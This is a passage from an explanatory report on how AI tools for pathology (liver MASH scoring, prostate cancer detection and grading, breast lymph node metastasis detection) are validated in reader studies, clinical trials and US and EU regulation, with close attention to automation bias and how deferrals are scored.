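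PathAI plans to monitor how often pathologists disagree with the algorithm by one point and by two points, and to investigate large changes in those rates. It also plans to compare the algorithm's scores with consensus scores on new cases. This second check is essential because the disagreement rates might not change if the algorithm deteriorated and pathologists kept accepting its scores.

### What regulators have qualified it for

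Regulators in Europe and the United States have "qualified" the program for scoring MASH biopsies in clinical trials, which means that drug companies can use it for that purpose. The qualification does not cover diagnosing patients in ordinary care. Pulaski and colleagues note that diagnostic use could require further training or validation.

The European Medicines Agency's opinion, adopted in February 2025, allows a single central pathologist to use the program to select patients and assess outcomes in mid-stage and late-stage trials. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is usable, look for additional findings, and take "an active role" by accepting or rejecting each score. The opinion covers one scanner model and the current version of the algorithm, and major changes might require a new qualification.

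On 8 December 2025, the FDA announced that it had qualified this tool, the first AI drug development tool it has qualified (FDA, 2025). Pathologists review the entire slide as well as the program's output before they accept or reject the scores, and they remain responsible for the interpretation, according to *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials* (Becker's Hospital Review). *US FDA qualifies first AI tool* (Pandey, 2025) reports that the agency based its decision on studies in which AI-assisted results were comparable to those of individual experts.

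The European opinion describes the program as a supplement to the pathologist rather than a substitute, but it expects the program and one pathologist to replace a panel of three. The agency was concerned that the algorithm would in effect score most slides in a trial, while two people scored the few for which a pathologist had rejected the algorithm's score. It therefore advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the rejected scores instead of the pathologists' scores for those slides. It leaves the procedure after a rejection up to each trial's protocol.

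## Prostate cancer detection: the evidence regulators require

Regulators have qualified AIM-MASH only for drug trials, but Paige Prostate, a program for detecting cancer in prostate biopsies, can contribute to a patient's diagnosis. In September 2021 it became the first pathology AI system the FDA authorised for sale. Paige had tested both the algorithm alone and pathologists with and without the program, and the FDA now requires the same of similar products. Pathologists found more cancers with the program, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how one counts the slides on which they wanted another test.

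### A marker shown after the first diagnosis

According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the program classifies each slide as suspicious or not suspicious for cancer. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single point where cancer is most likely. It does not outline, measure or grade the tumour.

The pathologist must examine the whole slide and reach a diagnosis before switching on the program's output. If the pathologist has found no cancer or is undecided, and the program flags the slide as suspicious, it prompts them to look again, starting at the marked point. A pathologist who has already diagnosed cancer doesn't need to do anything more, even if the program does not flag the slide. The procedure is meant to catch cancers the pathologist missed rather than correct mistaken diagnoses of cancer.

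### The reader study

Sixteen pathologists read 527 slides, 171 with cancer and 356 without, each from a different patient. Fourteen were generalists and two specialised in urological pathology. They diagnosed each slide without the program, then immediately again with its output on the screen. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant they wanted an antibody stain, more sections of tissue or a colleague's opinion, none of which the study allowed. The reference standard was the diagnosis in the original hospital report.

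Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity went from 88.4% to 89.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

The gain in sensitivity ranged from 0.6 to 24 points. Two generalists whose sensitivity started at about 73% and 75% contributed 74 of the 201 additional correct readings of cancer slides. Without them, the average gain would have been 5.3 points. One of the two also accounted for 49 of the net gain of 60 correct readings of benign slides. The two specialists gained 2.9 points in sensitivity on average and lost 1.3 in specificity.

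The FDA had several reasons to expect a smaller benefit in practice. Paige had deliberately included many cancers that are easy to overlook, and nearly half measured 0.5 mm or less. Pathologists can also order stains when in doubt, and a man usually has 12 to 14 biopsies, often with cancer in more than one. If a man has cancer in three biopsies and a pathologist has an independent 10.5% chance of missing each, the chance of missing all three is only about 0.1%, so the program could hardly improve on it. A man with one tiny tumour in one biopsy has much more to gain. The FDA acknowledged in its announcement that the study had not measured the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

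*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine use of a different program, which Pantanowitz and colleagues deployed as a second reader. It raised alerts on 509 of 11,429 slides. Pathologists took no further action on about 91% of the alerts, and one alert led them to a cancer they had overlooked. That alert was valuable for the patient, but a pathologist who has dismissed hundreds of alerts may look less carefully at the next one.

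### The algorithm alone and the pair

Paige tested the algorithm alone on a separate set of 728 slides. It correctly identified 294 of 311 slides with cancer (94.5%) and 392 of 417 benign slides (94.0%). Unlike the reader study, this test counted a cancer as missed if the algorithm put its marker in the wrong place, which accounted for eight of the 17 misses. The algorithm called 302 of the 311 cancer slides suspicious (97.1%).

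The two tests used different slides, so their results are not directly comparable. Raciti and colleagues, many of whom worked for Paige, published results for the algorithm and the pathologists on the same 610 slides. These are the slides from the FDA study plus 83 that the agency's analysis left out because they came from patients already represented. (The abstract gives 18 pathologists, but 16 completed the study.)

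| Same 610 slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Unassisted pathologists | 88.7% | 97.3% |
| Assisted pathologists | 96.6% | 98.0% |

Pathologists using the program came close to the algorithm's sensitivity and kept their own advantage in specificity. However, the comparison favours the pathologists, because they could defer a diagnosis and the algorithm could not.

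### How to count a deferral

The FDA counted a deferral as positive, so it was correct on a cancer slide and wrong on a benign one. Raciti and colleagues counted it as correct on both kinds of slide, reasoning that a stain or second opinion would most likely have led to the right diagnosis. A pathologist who deferred on every slide would therefore have had 100% sensitivity under either method, but 0% specificity under the FDA's and 100% under Raciti's.

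The FDA summary gives enough detail to score its 527 slides in different ways.

| How a deferral counts | Sensitivity, unassisted to assisted | Specificity, unassisted to assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (FDA) | 89.5% to 96.8% | 88.4% to 89.5% |
| Always correct (Raciti) | 89.5% to 96.8% | 97.7% to 98.2% |
| Never correct | 75.6% to 80.2% | 88.4% to 89.5% |

If only a definite diagnosis of cancer counts, the gain in sensitivity is 4.6 percentage points instead of 7.3. Working alone, each pathologist called an average of 18 cancer slides benign. With the program, they changed about three of these to "cancer" and between ten and eleven to "defer". The marker mainly made pathologists doubt a benign diagnosis.

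Deferring a diagnosis is useful here because it leads to a stain that can settle the question, so these deferrals should not count as failures. They also added little work. Pathologists deferred slightly less often on benign slides, so the average number of deferrals per pathologist rose only from about 57 to 60. But the benefit depends on the results of the later tests, which the study did not include.

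Pathologists can also withdraw a deferral too soon. In 153 readings, they changed "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the algorithm's output. They were right in 145 of these, which would have saved unnecessary stains, but in the other eight the slide contained cancer. The program's procedure for prompting a second look does not protect against this error if the algorithm has also missed the cancer.

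### Correct readings that became wrong

*Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller experiment in which Paige's researchers tested an earlier version of the program. Three general pathologists, who could not defer a diagnosis, read slides without the program and then with it about four weeks later. Their average sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%, and from 46% to 83% for tumours under 0.6 mm. Specificity fell from 97% to 95%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

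The published counts show how many readings changed in each direction. The FDA and Raciti (2023) report figures from the same experiment, so the large difference between them is due mainly to how each scored deferrals.

| | FDA analysis | Raciti 2023 | Raciti 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides and readers | 527 × 16 | 610 × 16 | 232 × 3 |
| Deferrals | Positive | Correct | Not allowed |
| Wrong readings that became right | 369 | 341 | 61 |
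| Right readings that became wrong | 108 | 54 | 22 |
| Of these, after a wrong output | Not reported | Probably 46 | 5 |

In 83 of the 108 lost readings in the FDA analysis, a pathologist changed "no cancer" to "defer" on a benign slide. In practice, these changes would have led to an unnecessary test rather than a wrong diagnosis. In another 13, a pathologist changed the reading of a benign slide to "cancer". The remaining 12 were readings of cancer slides, where pathologists changed "cancer" to "no cancer" four times and "defer" to "no cancer" eight times.

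The 2023 paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of its 54 changes from a correct reading to a wrong one followed a wrong output from the program. The text attributes 85.2% of them (46) to the program. A figure caption gives 0.08%, which would be eight if it is a share of all 9,760 pairs of readings. The higher number is almost certainly right, because the paper separately describes 12 readings, already more than eight, in which the program wrongly called a benign slide suspicious and a pathologist changed a correct "benign" to "cancer".

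Those 46 readings are only 0.5% of the total, but the program was rarely wrong. It misclassified 27 slides, which accounted for 432 readings. The 46 are 11% of those, so when pathologists had initially been right or had deferred, a wrong output was followed by a wrong diagnosis at least 11% of the time. In another 114 readings, pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a deferral, and the paper attributes 112 of these changes to the program.

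In the 2020 experiment, 22 readings changed from right to wrong when pathologists used the algorithm. The algorithm was right in 17 of these, and ordinary inconsistency over four weeks probably explains most of the 17. The algorithm was wrong on seven slides, which gives 21 readings. The published counts imply that pathologists got 12 of these 21 right unassisted, and then got five of those 12 wrong with the algorithm. That is a high proportion of very few readings, and one sentence in the paper does not fit these totals.

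### What the fixed reading order can show

An advantage of reading each slide twice in a row, first without the program's output and then with it, is that the first answer was recorded only minutes earlier, so a change is much more likely to be a response to the output. This is why most of the lost readings in the 2023 paper followed a wrong output, whereas most of those in the 2020 experiment did not. Paige also tells laboratories to use the program in this order.

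But every assisted reading was also a second look at the same slide, and some pathologists might have found the missed cancer simply by looking again. Raciti and colleagues reject this explanation because the algorithm was right in all 341 readings that became correct. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the algorithm gives only two answers, so when it and the pathologist are both wrong, they agree. The pathologist then has no prompt to reconsider and may feel reassured. Nearly all corrections would therefore occur on slides where the algorithm was right, however many errors a second look could correct by itself.

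Researchers could measure the effect of looking again by hiding the algorithm's output in a random half of the second readings. They would also have to ensure that pathologists take the first reading seriously. Pathologists who know they will see the output later may search less carefully at first, which would lower unassisted accuracy and exaggerate the gain.

Committing to an answer first may also have kept pathologists from being misled by wrong outputs, as advocates of cognitive forcing would expect. The results may therefore not apply to a laboratory that shows the marker as soon as the slide opens.

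### Grading a cancer after finding it

Unlike Paige Prostate, some programs grade tumours, and the grade helps doctors decide whether to treat a man or only monitor him. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, tested an algorithm that outlines suspected cancer, colours it by growth pattern and suggests one of the five grade groups.

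Fourteen readers, three of them still in training, graded 100 biopsies unassisted and graded them again with the algorithm at least three months later. Twelve of them then did the same with 87 biopsies from another collection, with two weeks between readings. The researchers measured agreement with experts by quadratically weighted kappa. Unlike the linear version, it squares the distance between grades, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

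| Median or average kappa | Original hospital | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.854 | 0.748 |
| Unassisted readers | 0.799 | 0.733 |
| Assisted readers | 0.872 | 0.786 |

Assisted readers did significantly better than unassisted ones in both sets. They also did slightly better than the algorithm, though the paper does not report a test of that difference. On 60 more biopsies that they saw only with assistance, the readers had a kappa of 0.910 and the algorithm had 0.905.

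Of the ten readers who scored below the algorithm when unassisted, nine improved. The four who already scored above it did not improve, but their scores fell by no more than 0.013. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a reader who was unlucky in the first round would tend to improve in the second anyway. Still, the weaker readers gained much more than the strongest lost. In the second collection, 11 of the 12 readers improved.

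Everyone read unassisted first, so practice may also have contributed. Bulten and colleagues recommend random order for future studies. Google's researchers used random order in a study published the same year, *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020). Twenty general pathologists graded 240 biopsies with and without an algorithm, at least four weeks apart, switching between the two conditions after every ten cases. With the algorithm, their agreement with specialists rose from 69.7% to 75.3%, and practice cannot easily explain the gain.

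### What the US regulation asks for

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate through its De Novo route, which is for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices. This created a category that later products can join by showing substantial equivalence to a device already in it. The rule for the category is 21 CFR 864.3750, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

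The rule requires a manufacturer to test the algorithm on its own, including on difficult cases and with several scanners, and also to study "the intended users with and without the software device". The cases must represent the patients whom users are likely to see, including those with challenging diagnoses. The summary of results must include breakdowns by relevant factors such as patient characteristics, user experience and scanning equipment.

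The label must describe the software as an adjunct, meaning an addition to the pathologist's own examination. It must also include instructions to use the software with a complete standard evaluation of the slide image, and describe situations in which the software may fail.

Such a study should reveal a product that makes pathologists less accurate on average. But a product could raise average accuracy and still mislead pathologists badly whenever it was wrong, and the required results might not reveal this. The rule does not require manufacturers to report results separately for cases the algorithm got right and wrong, or to test overrides, for example by counting how often pathologists reject correct and incorrect outputs. The order that created the category, in the Federal Register (2023), lists only two risks to health, false negative and false positive classification, and does not mention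 over-reliance as a cause of either.

The FDA can look at more than the rule specifies. Its Paige summary reports how many readings changed in each direction, which many published studies omit, but does not connect those changes to the algorithm's output on the same slides.

A regulator might reasonably hesitate to set a pass mark for pathologists' accuracy on slides the algorithm gets wrong, because a good algorithm gets few wrong. Paige Prostate misclassified 27 slides, too few for a precise estimate, and adding more failures to a study could make pathologists unusually cautious. Reporting pathologists' accuracy separately for correct and wrong outputs is much easier, because any study with assisted readings already has the data and needs no extra slides or pathologists.

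The same data also show that pathologists sometimes overrode the algorithm. On Raciti's 610 slides, assisted pathologists answered "no cancer" in roughly 103 readings of cancer slides. The algorithm missed five cancers, which can account for at most 80 of these readings. In the other 20 or more, a pathologist kept or chose a benign diagnosis although the algorithm had correctly called the slide suspicious. At least one of its markers was in the wrong place, so some of these pathologists may have looked at the marked spot and correctly seen no cancer there.

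### European law and international guidance

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Medical software counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it.

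Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

Europe's Article 14 directly addresses over-reliance and overriding but does not require a reader study to measure either. The US rule requires a reader study, but the study does not have to measure over-reliance. The prescribing experiment also suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

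International guidance supports testing the human and the AI together. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" rather than the model in isolation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025. The principles are general, so developers choose the study design and the measures.

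### Validations in 2025 and 2026

Current studies range from evaluations of routine use in several hospitals to tests in which no pathologist sees the algorithm's output. The Articulate Pro study, published as *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, evaluated Paige's prostate software in the normal work of three NHS trusts. According to the trade magazine CLP, AI assistance made diagnoses more consistent, reduced the laboratories' workload and shortened the wait for results by nearly a day.

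Four pathologists read 810 biopsy cores with and without Paige Prostate in a study whose data and revised analysis Balcı (2026), in *Revision 1*, has put online. All four became more sensitive, with gains of 1.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and none became less specific. *Performance Metrics Analysis*, from the same project, reports how many diagnoses each pathologist changed but not how many of the changes were mistakes. That number follows from the published results:

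right readings that became wrong = (all changes − net gain in correct readings) / 2

| Pathologist | Diagnoses changed | Net gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

The program's benefit clearly outweighed its harm for the first three. The fourth changed nearly as many diagnoses as the first, but a much larger share of those changes were wrong. An average over all four would hide this difference. The formula works for any study that has two possible diagnoses and reports both figures, though it cannot show which changes followed a wrong output.

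This study seems to have scored deferrals in yet another way. Pathologists gave no grade in 135 readings of cores with cancer. They called the core benign in 55, requested an antibody stain in 74 and a consultation in six. The published sensitivities imply 139 missed cancers, so the analysis evidently counted nearly all of these requests as misses, whereas the FDA would have counted them as correct. The sensitivities of 83% to 93% without the program therefore cannot be compared with the 89.5% in Paige's study.

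The reference standard may also favour the algorithm. A senior pathologist regraded only the cores on which the algorithm and the original report disagreed, and the other cores kept their original grades. The regrading found cancers originally reported as benign, but an error shared by the algorithm and the report could remain in the reference standard and count as a correct answer.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng et al., 2026) tested a different program, developed with slides from Indian hospitals. Eleven pathologists read 150 slides without it, and the algorithm analysed the same slides separately. The algorithm correctly identified all 109 slides with cancer and 38 of the 41 benign slides, while the pathologists' majority vote was correct on 107 and 39. Matching the majority vote of 11 pathologists is impressive, especially on hand-stained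 slides that vary in colour. A program this sensitive could be very useful where specialists are scarce.

The researchers call the program assistive, but nobody used it to make a diagnosis in the study. The study therefore did not measure how pathologists would respond to the program's errors, which were much more common in grading than in detection. The program gave the same grade group as the experts for only 57 of the 109 cancers, and when it differed, it more often gave a higher group than a lower one. A pathologist who let these suggestions influence the final grade might overgrade some tumours, and some men could receive treatment when monitoring would have been enough. The 11 pathologists had already graded every slide unassisted, so a second round with the suggestions on screen would have shown how much their grades changed and whether they came closer to the experts'.

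## Lymph nodes in breast cancer: from a reader study to routine practice

Researchers have tested algorithms that look for breast cancer in lymph nodes, both in laboratory reader studies and in diagnosing patients. A surgeon removes the sentinel nodes, the first to receive lymph from the tumour, and a pathologist searches them for metastases (deposits of cancer that has spread). About two thirds of these specimens contain no metastases, and the metastases can be tiny.

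Treatment depends on the size of the tumour deposits in the lymph nodes. A macrometastasis measures at least 2 mm and a micrometastasis between 0.2 and 2 mm. Patients with either generally need further treatment after surgery. Smaller deposits count as isolated tumour cells and usually don't change treatment, unless the patient had chemotherapy before surgery, in which case they show that some of the cancer survived it.

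### The laboratory study

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested Google's assistant, LYNA. Six pathologists, none of them breast specialists, read 70 slides with and without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomised whether each pathologist began with or without assistance. Three other pathologists set the reference standard using antibody stains, which the six did not have.

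Average sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83% to 91% with LYNA (p = 0.02). Six pathologists each read 19 such slides, and they were correct in 95 of 114 readings without LYNA and 104 with it. On one slide, which had more than 200 scattered tumour cells but no solid deposit, all six missed the metastasis both with and without LYNA. On the other 18, misses fell from 13 to four. With LYNA, pathologists also needed about half as long for a slide with a micrometastasis (61 seconds instead of 117) and somewhat less time for a tumour-free one (111 instead of 137).

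LYNA outlined suspicious areas in cyan if its confidence was high and in green if moderate. To keep pathologists from tiring of false alarms, the researchers limited the outlines to three per slide unless more than three were cyan. LYNA still outlined areas on eight of the 24 tumour-free slides, but the pathologists dismissed all of these outlines and made no false positive diagnoses with assistance.

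On one slide with a macrometastasis, LYNA correctly outlined the tumour in green, but all six assisted pathologists called the slide negative. Four of them also missed the tumour without assistance, while the other two found it. Steiner and colleagues considered the assistance neither helpful nor harmful here because pathologists missed the tumour without it too, but that doesn't account for the two who found it. A difference of two readings could easily be chance, though the green outline may also have led them to think the area was less worrying than it looked.

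The experiment could not test whether pathologists trust the algorithm too much when it marks nothing on a slide, because LYNA outlined at least one area on every slide that contained a metastasis. Two later reader studies found similar or larger time savings. In *Artificial intelligence helps pathologists*, three pathologists read 167 slides, taking an average of 58 seconds per slide with an algorithm and 129 without. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, six pathologists were about 31% faster with assistance, but false alarms affected their reading time on tumour-free slides, a few of which took slightly longer than without assistance.

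### CONFIDENT-B: the algorithm in daily diagnosis

A hospital in Utrecht then used a commercial algorithm, Visiopharm's Metastasis Detection app, to diagnose patients in a trial called CONFIDENT-B, which ran from September 2022 to May 2023. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial included 190 specimens, each containing all the sentinel nodes from one side of a patient's body. The laboratory cut five slides from every block of tissue, so a pathologist had about nine slides to search per specimen.

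The five breast pathologists alternated between two weeks with the algorithm and two weeks without it, because switching case by case would have been impractical in a busy laboratory. This gave 100 assisted specimens and 90 unassisted ones. Whenever a pathologist saw no tumour on the routine slides, with or without the algorithm, the laboratory made antibody-stained slides from neighbouring sections. It made none for specimens in which the pathologist had already found tumour.

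The hospital had good reason to want fewer stains. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* (Flach, Fransen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had spent over €13,000 on staining 95 sentinel nodes to find nine metastases, six of which made no difference to treatment. But the team thought that introducing an algorithm without the stain as a backup was too big a step.

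The table shows how many metastases the pathologists found before staining, and how many the algorithm outlined in the assisted specimens.

| | Unassisted pathologists | Assisted pathologists | Algorithm, same specimens as assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Micrometastases | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Macrometastases | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
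| All | 19 of 34 | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

Sensitivity for micrometastases was 80% with the algorithm (eight of ten; 95% confidence interval 44% to 97%) and 50% without it (seven of 14; 23% to 77%). This fits the laboratory result, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few cases, one more missed micrometastasis would have lowered the assisted figure to 70%.

The unassisted figure is also much lower than the 83% in Steiner's experiment. Time may be part of the reason. Steiner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pathologists under time pressure found an average of 38% of micrometastases, while one pathologist without a time limit found 89%. The Utrecht pathologists also knew that a stain would follow whenever they found nothing, so they had less reason to keep searching.

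### How the imbalance between the arms affects the main result

The trial's main outcome was how often pathologists needed the antibody stain to find a metastasis. They needed it almost as often with the algorithm (10 of 25 metastases, 40%) as without it (15 of 34, 44%). The relative risk, the first percentage divided by the second, was 0.907, with a confidence interval from 0.467 to 1.654.

However, the two groups of specimens differed by chance. The assisted group had fewer metastases, and a much larger share of them were isolated tumour cells, which pathologists rarely find without a stain, so an unadjusted comparison is biased against the algorithm. After adjusting for metastasis size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.680 (95% confidence interval 0.347 to 0.878), a statistically significant reduction.

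A simpler adjustment assumes that both groups had the same mix of sizes as all 59 metastases together, and that pathologists needed the stain as often for each size as they actually did. They would then have needed it for about 30% of metastases with the algorithm and 53% without, a ratio of 0.57. Adjusting was right, and both methods favour the algorithm. But the main finding depends on the adjustment, and with so few metastases, how large the effect appears depends on the method.

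The outcome also leaves out most of the staining. About two thirds of specimens contained no metastasis, and under the trial's rule the laboratory stained these however well the algorithm performed. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that the algorithm saved about €3,000 of the roughly €36,000 that staining would otherwise have cost during the trial.

Pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds to read the routine slides of a specimen with the algorithm and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the assisted specimens had more slides. These averages come from only 27 timed readings, 23 of them by the same pathologist. The four pathologists who used the algorithm found it easy to use and said it made their work more enjoyable.

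### Why the algorithm's 18 and the pathologists' 15 are different scores

On the same 25 specimens with metastases, the algorithm outlined tumour in 18 and the assisted pathologists identified it in 15. The assisted pathologists therefore seem to have done worse than the algorithm alone, but their task was different from the algorithm's.

To score the algorithm, a researcher looked at where the tumour was, sometimes using the antibody stain, and checked whether the algorithm had outlined it. An outline of any colour counted as a hit, and outlines elsewhere on the slide did not lower the score. By this rule, an algorithm that outlined every cell on every slide would have scored 25 out of 25.

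The pathologists had to decide which outlines contained tumour. On average, each slide had 7.1 yellow outlines (low suspicion), 1.7 orange ones (intermediate) and 1.7 red ones (high). Most of the outlines surrounded harmless structures such as blood vessels, nerves and immune cells. Each specimen had more than nine slides on average, and therefore about 100 outlines. Three quarters of the assisted specimens contained no metastasis.

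Most false alarms were easy to recognise, and a pathologist could dismiss several at a glance if they lay close together. But at the average rate, the 12 or so slides in a timed specimen would have had more than 120 outlines, so a pathologist who finished in 3 minutes 41 seconds would have had less than two seconds for each, even without looking at the rest of the tissue. This estimate is rough, because the timed slides may have had fewer outlines than average.

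A fairer comparison would require a positive or negative result from the algorithm for each specimen. Researchers could, for example, count a specimen as positive only if it had a red outline, and report how many tumour-free specimens this rule would misclassify. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 metastases had a red outline. The slides averaged 1.7 red outlines each, so the rule would probably have produced many false positives.

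The trial also could not count the pathologists' false positives. If a pathologist diagnosed a metastasis on the routine slides, the laboratory accepted the diagnosis without staining, so the reference standard treated it as correct. If an assisted pathologist had mistaken an outlined blood vessel for tumour, that diagnosis would have counted as correct too. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors very unlikely and cite a retrospective study of the same algorithm by Challa and colleagues, in which one of three assisted pathologists made one false positive diagnosis in 102 cases. Staining a random sample of the positive specimens would have tested this directly.

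### The micrometastasis in yellow and orange

The assisted pathologists missed two of the ten micrometastases. One was in tissue damaged by heat from the surgical instruments, and neither the algorithm nor the pathologist could have detected it on the routine slide. The algorithm had partly outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist still called the specimen negative. The pathologists also did not report at least two deposits of isolated tumour cells that the algorithm had outlined until the laboratory stained the slides.

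Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist did not check the yellow and orange outlines around the micrometastasis, but the participating pathologists said they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. The pathologist may have overlooked the area, or looked at it and judged it benign. A record of which outlines the pathologist opened could have helped to distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. A better way of moving between outlines would help if the area was overlooked, while an antibody stain might be needed if it was misjudged.

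Like the numerical confidence scores in the laryngeal experiment, the colours do not show how likely the algorithm is to be right. The app draws yellow, orange and red outlines at settings of 50%, 80% and 95%, and a pathologist could easily take yellow to mean a 50% chance of tumour. Visiopharm warns users not to interpret the colours as confidence in the usual sense. Yellow outlines very rarely contain tumour. A pathologist who learns this from experience will reasonably pay less attention to them, and will then be more likely to miss the few that do contain tumour.

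LYNA's limit of three outlines per slide would remove most of the yellow ones. Pathologists could then examine the remaining outlines more carefully, but the limit might have hidden the micrometastasis that the pathologist overlooked in Utrecht. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues prefer to keep all the outlines and sort them into three galleries by colour, which would make them faster to check. Pathologists would still have to look outside the galleries, or they could miss tumour that the algorithm did not select, as cytologists can when they read only selected fields.

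False alarms were more common in patients treated before surgery, with about 15 outlines per slide compared with eight in other patients. Small deposits matter most in the treated patients, because even isolated tumour cells can affect their further treatment.

Other software may raise fewer false alarms. *Head-to-head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools for detecting lymph-node metastases* (2025) tested the Utrecht app and a competitor, DeepPath LYDIA, on nodes from 455 patients with six types of cancer. Both tools found macrometastases very reliably. LYDIA was slightly more sensitive to smaller deposits and generally raised fewer false alarms, though both raised many.

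### What the antibody stain caught

In Utrecht, the antibody stain provided a second chance whenever the pathologist had seen no tumour, whether or not the algorithm had outlined any.

| Specimens in which the pathologist saw no tumour | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 71 | 85 |
| Stain found isolated tumour cells | 7 | 8 |
| Stain found a micrometastasis | 7 | 2 |
| Stain found a macrometastasis | 1 | 0 |

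Without the stain, eight of the 71 unassisted negative reports would have missed a micrometastasis or macrometastasis, compared with two of the 85 assisted ones. The algorithm seems to make a negative reading considerably safer, though part of the difference arises because the assisted group had fewer metastases.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose that laboratories with the algorithm stop staining negative specimens, except those from patients treated before surgery. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if laboratories keep staining them. Their argument that this would be safe relies mainly on the algorithm's own performance. It outlined 23 of the trial's 24 micrometastases and could not have detected the other on the slide it was given.

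But under this policy, patients would depend on the pathologist's report, and assisted pathologists missed two of ten micrometastases. At the trial's rates, 100 specimens would include 12 or 13 micrometastases, and about 58 of the 100 specimens would come from patients without earlier treatment. If pathologists missed a fifth of the micrometastases, the policy would leave one or two undetected per 100 specimens. If they missed only as many as the algorithm, it would leave about one undetected per 330 specimens. Ten micrometastases are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

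Missing some metastases might be acceptable. Staining misses some too, because the five routine and five stained sections together cover only about 10% of the tissue block. Steiner and colleagues also note that finding a micrometastasis may make only a small difference to a patient's outlook. Pathologists might search more carefully if they knew that no stain would follow, which could mean fewer misses but less time saved.

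If laboratories stopped staining, they would also lose their only routine way of finding out what assisted pathologists miss. They could still get some of this information by staining a random sample of the specimens that assisted pathologists call negative. The sample would have to be large, because only about one in 40 such specimens in the trial contained a micrometastasis.

Of 16 Dutch laboratories that answered a survey, 12 always stained sentinel nodes before the pathologist looked at the routine slides. These 12 could save more stains than Utrecht did, but their pathologists would have to give up a stained slide they now have from the start.

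### Prostate biopsies in routine use

The companion trial, CONFIDENT-P, tested Paige Prostate Detect at the same hospital. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 237 slides from 82 patients, again in alternating two-week periods. With the algorithm, pathologists used the stain less often per cancer detected, with a relative risk of 0.55 per patient (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 per slide (0.29 to 0.52). They were also more often confident in their diagnoses (80% against 56%). They were no faster, with a median of 139 seconds per slide with the algorithm and 112 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

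The algorithm may not account for the whole reduction in stains. In the control periods, pathologists read the routine and stained slides together. In the assisted periods, they requested stains only when needed, although every slide without visible cancer still got one. A laboratory could adopt this rule without an algorithm and might avoid some of the stains. The trial would have needed a third group that followed the new rule without the algorithm to measure the algorithm's contribution.

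The Articulate Pro study in three English hospitals had no compulsory stain. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* compared cases before and after the hospitals introduced Paige's software. The share of cases in which pathologists requested an antibody stain fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. The average time to a finished report fell by 30 hours at one hospital but showed no statistically significant change at the other two.

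In Utrecht, the laboratory still stained every negative specimen, so fewer stains meant that pathologists had found more tumours without them. In England, however, pathologists could decide that a stain was unnecessary, and the researchers did not stain those cases to check. The proportion of cancer diagnoses did not change significantly, which rules out a large shift but not a few missed cancers.

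The pathologists ranked the software's support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. All eight who answered the survey at the end of the study agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. In one phase, though, the software flagged nothing in 54 cases, and the final diagnosis was benign in only 43 of them. Of the other 11, nine had suspicious areas too small or unclear to call cancer, and two had cancer. In the later phase, where pathologists could see the output from the start, the final diagnosis was benign in 114 of the 120 cases in which the software flagged nothing. A cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed would have counted as benign.

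### Monitoring disagreements and skill

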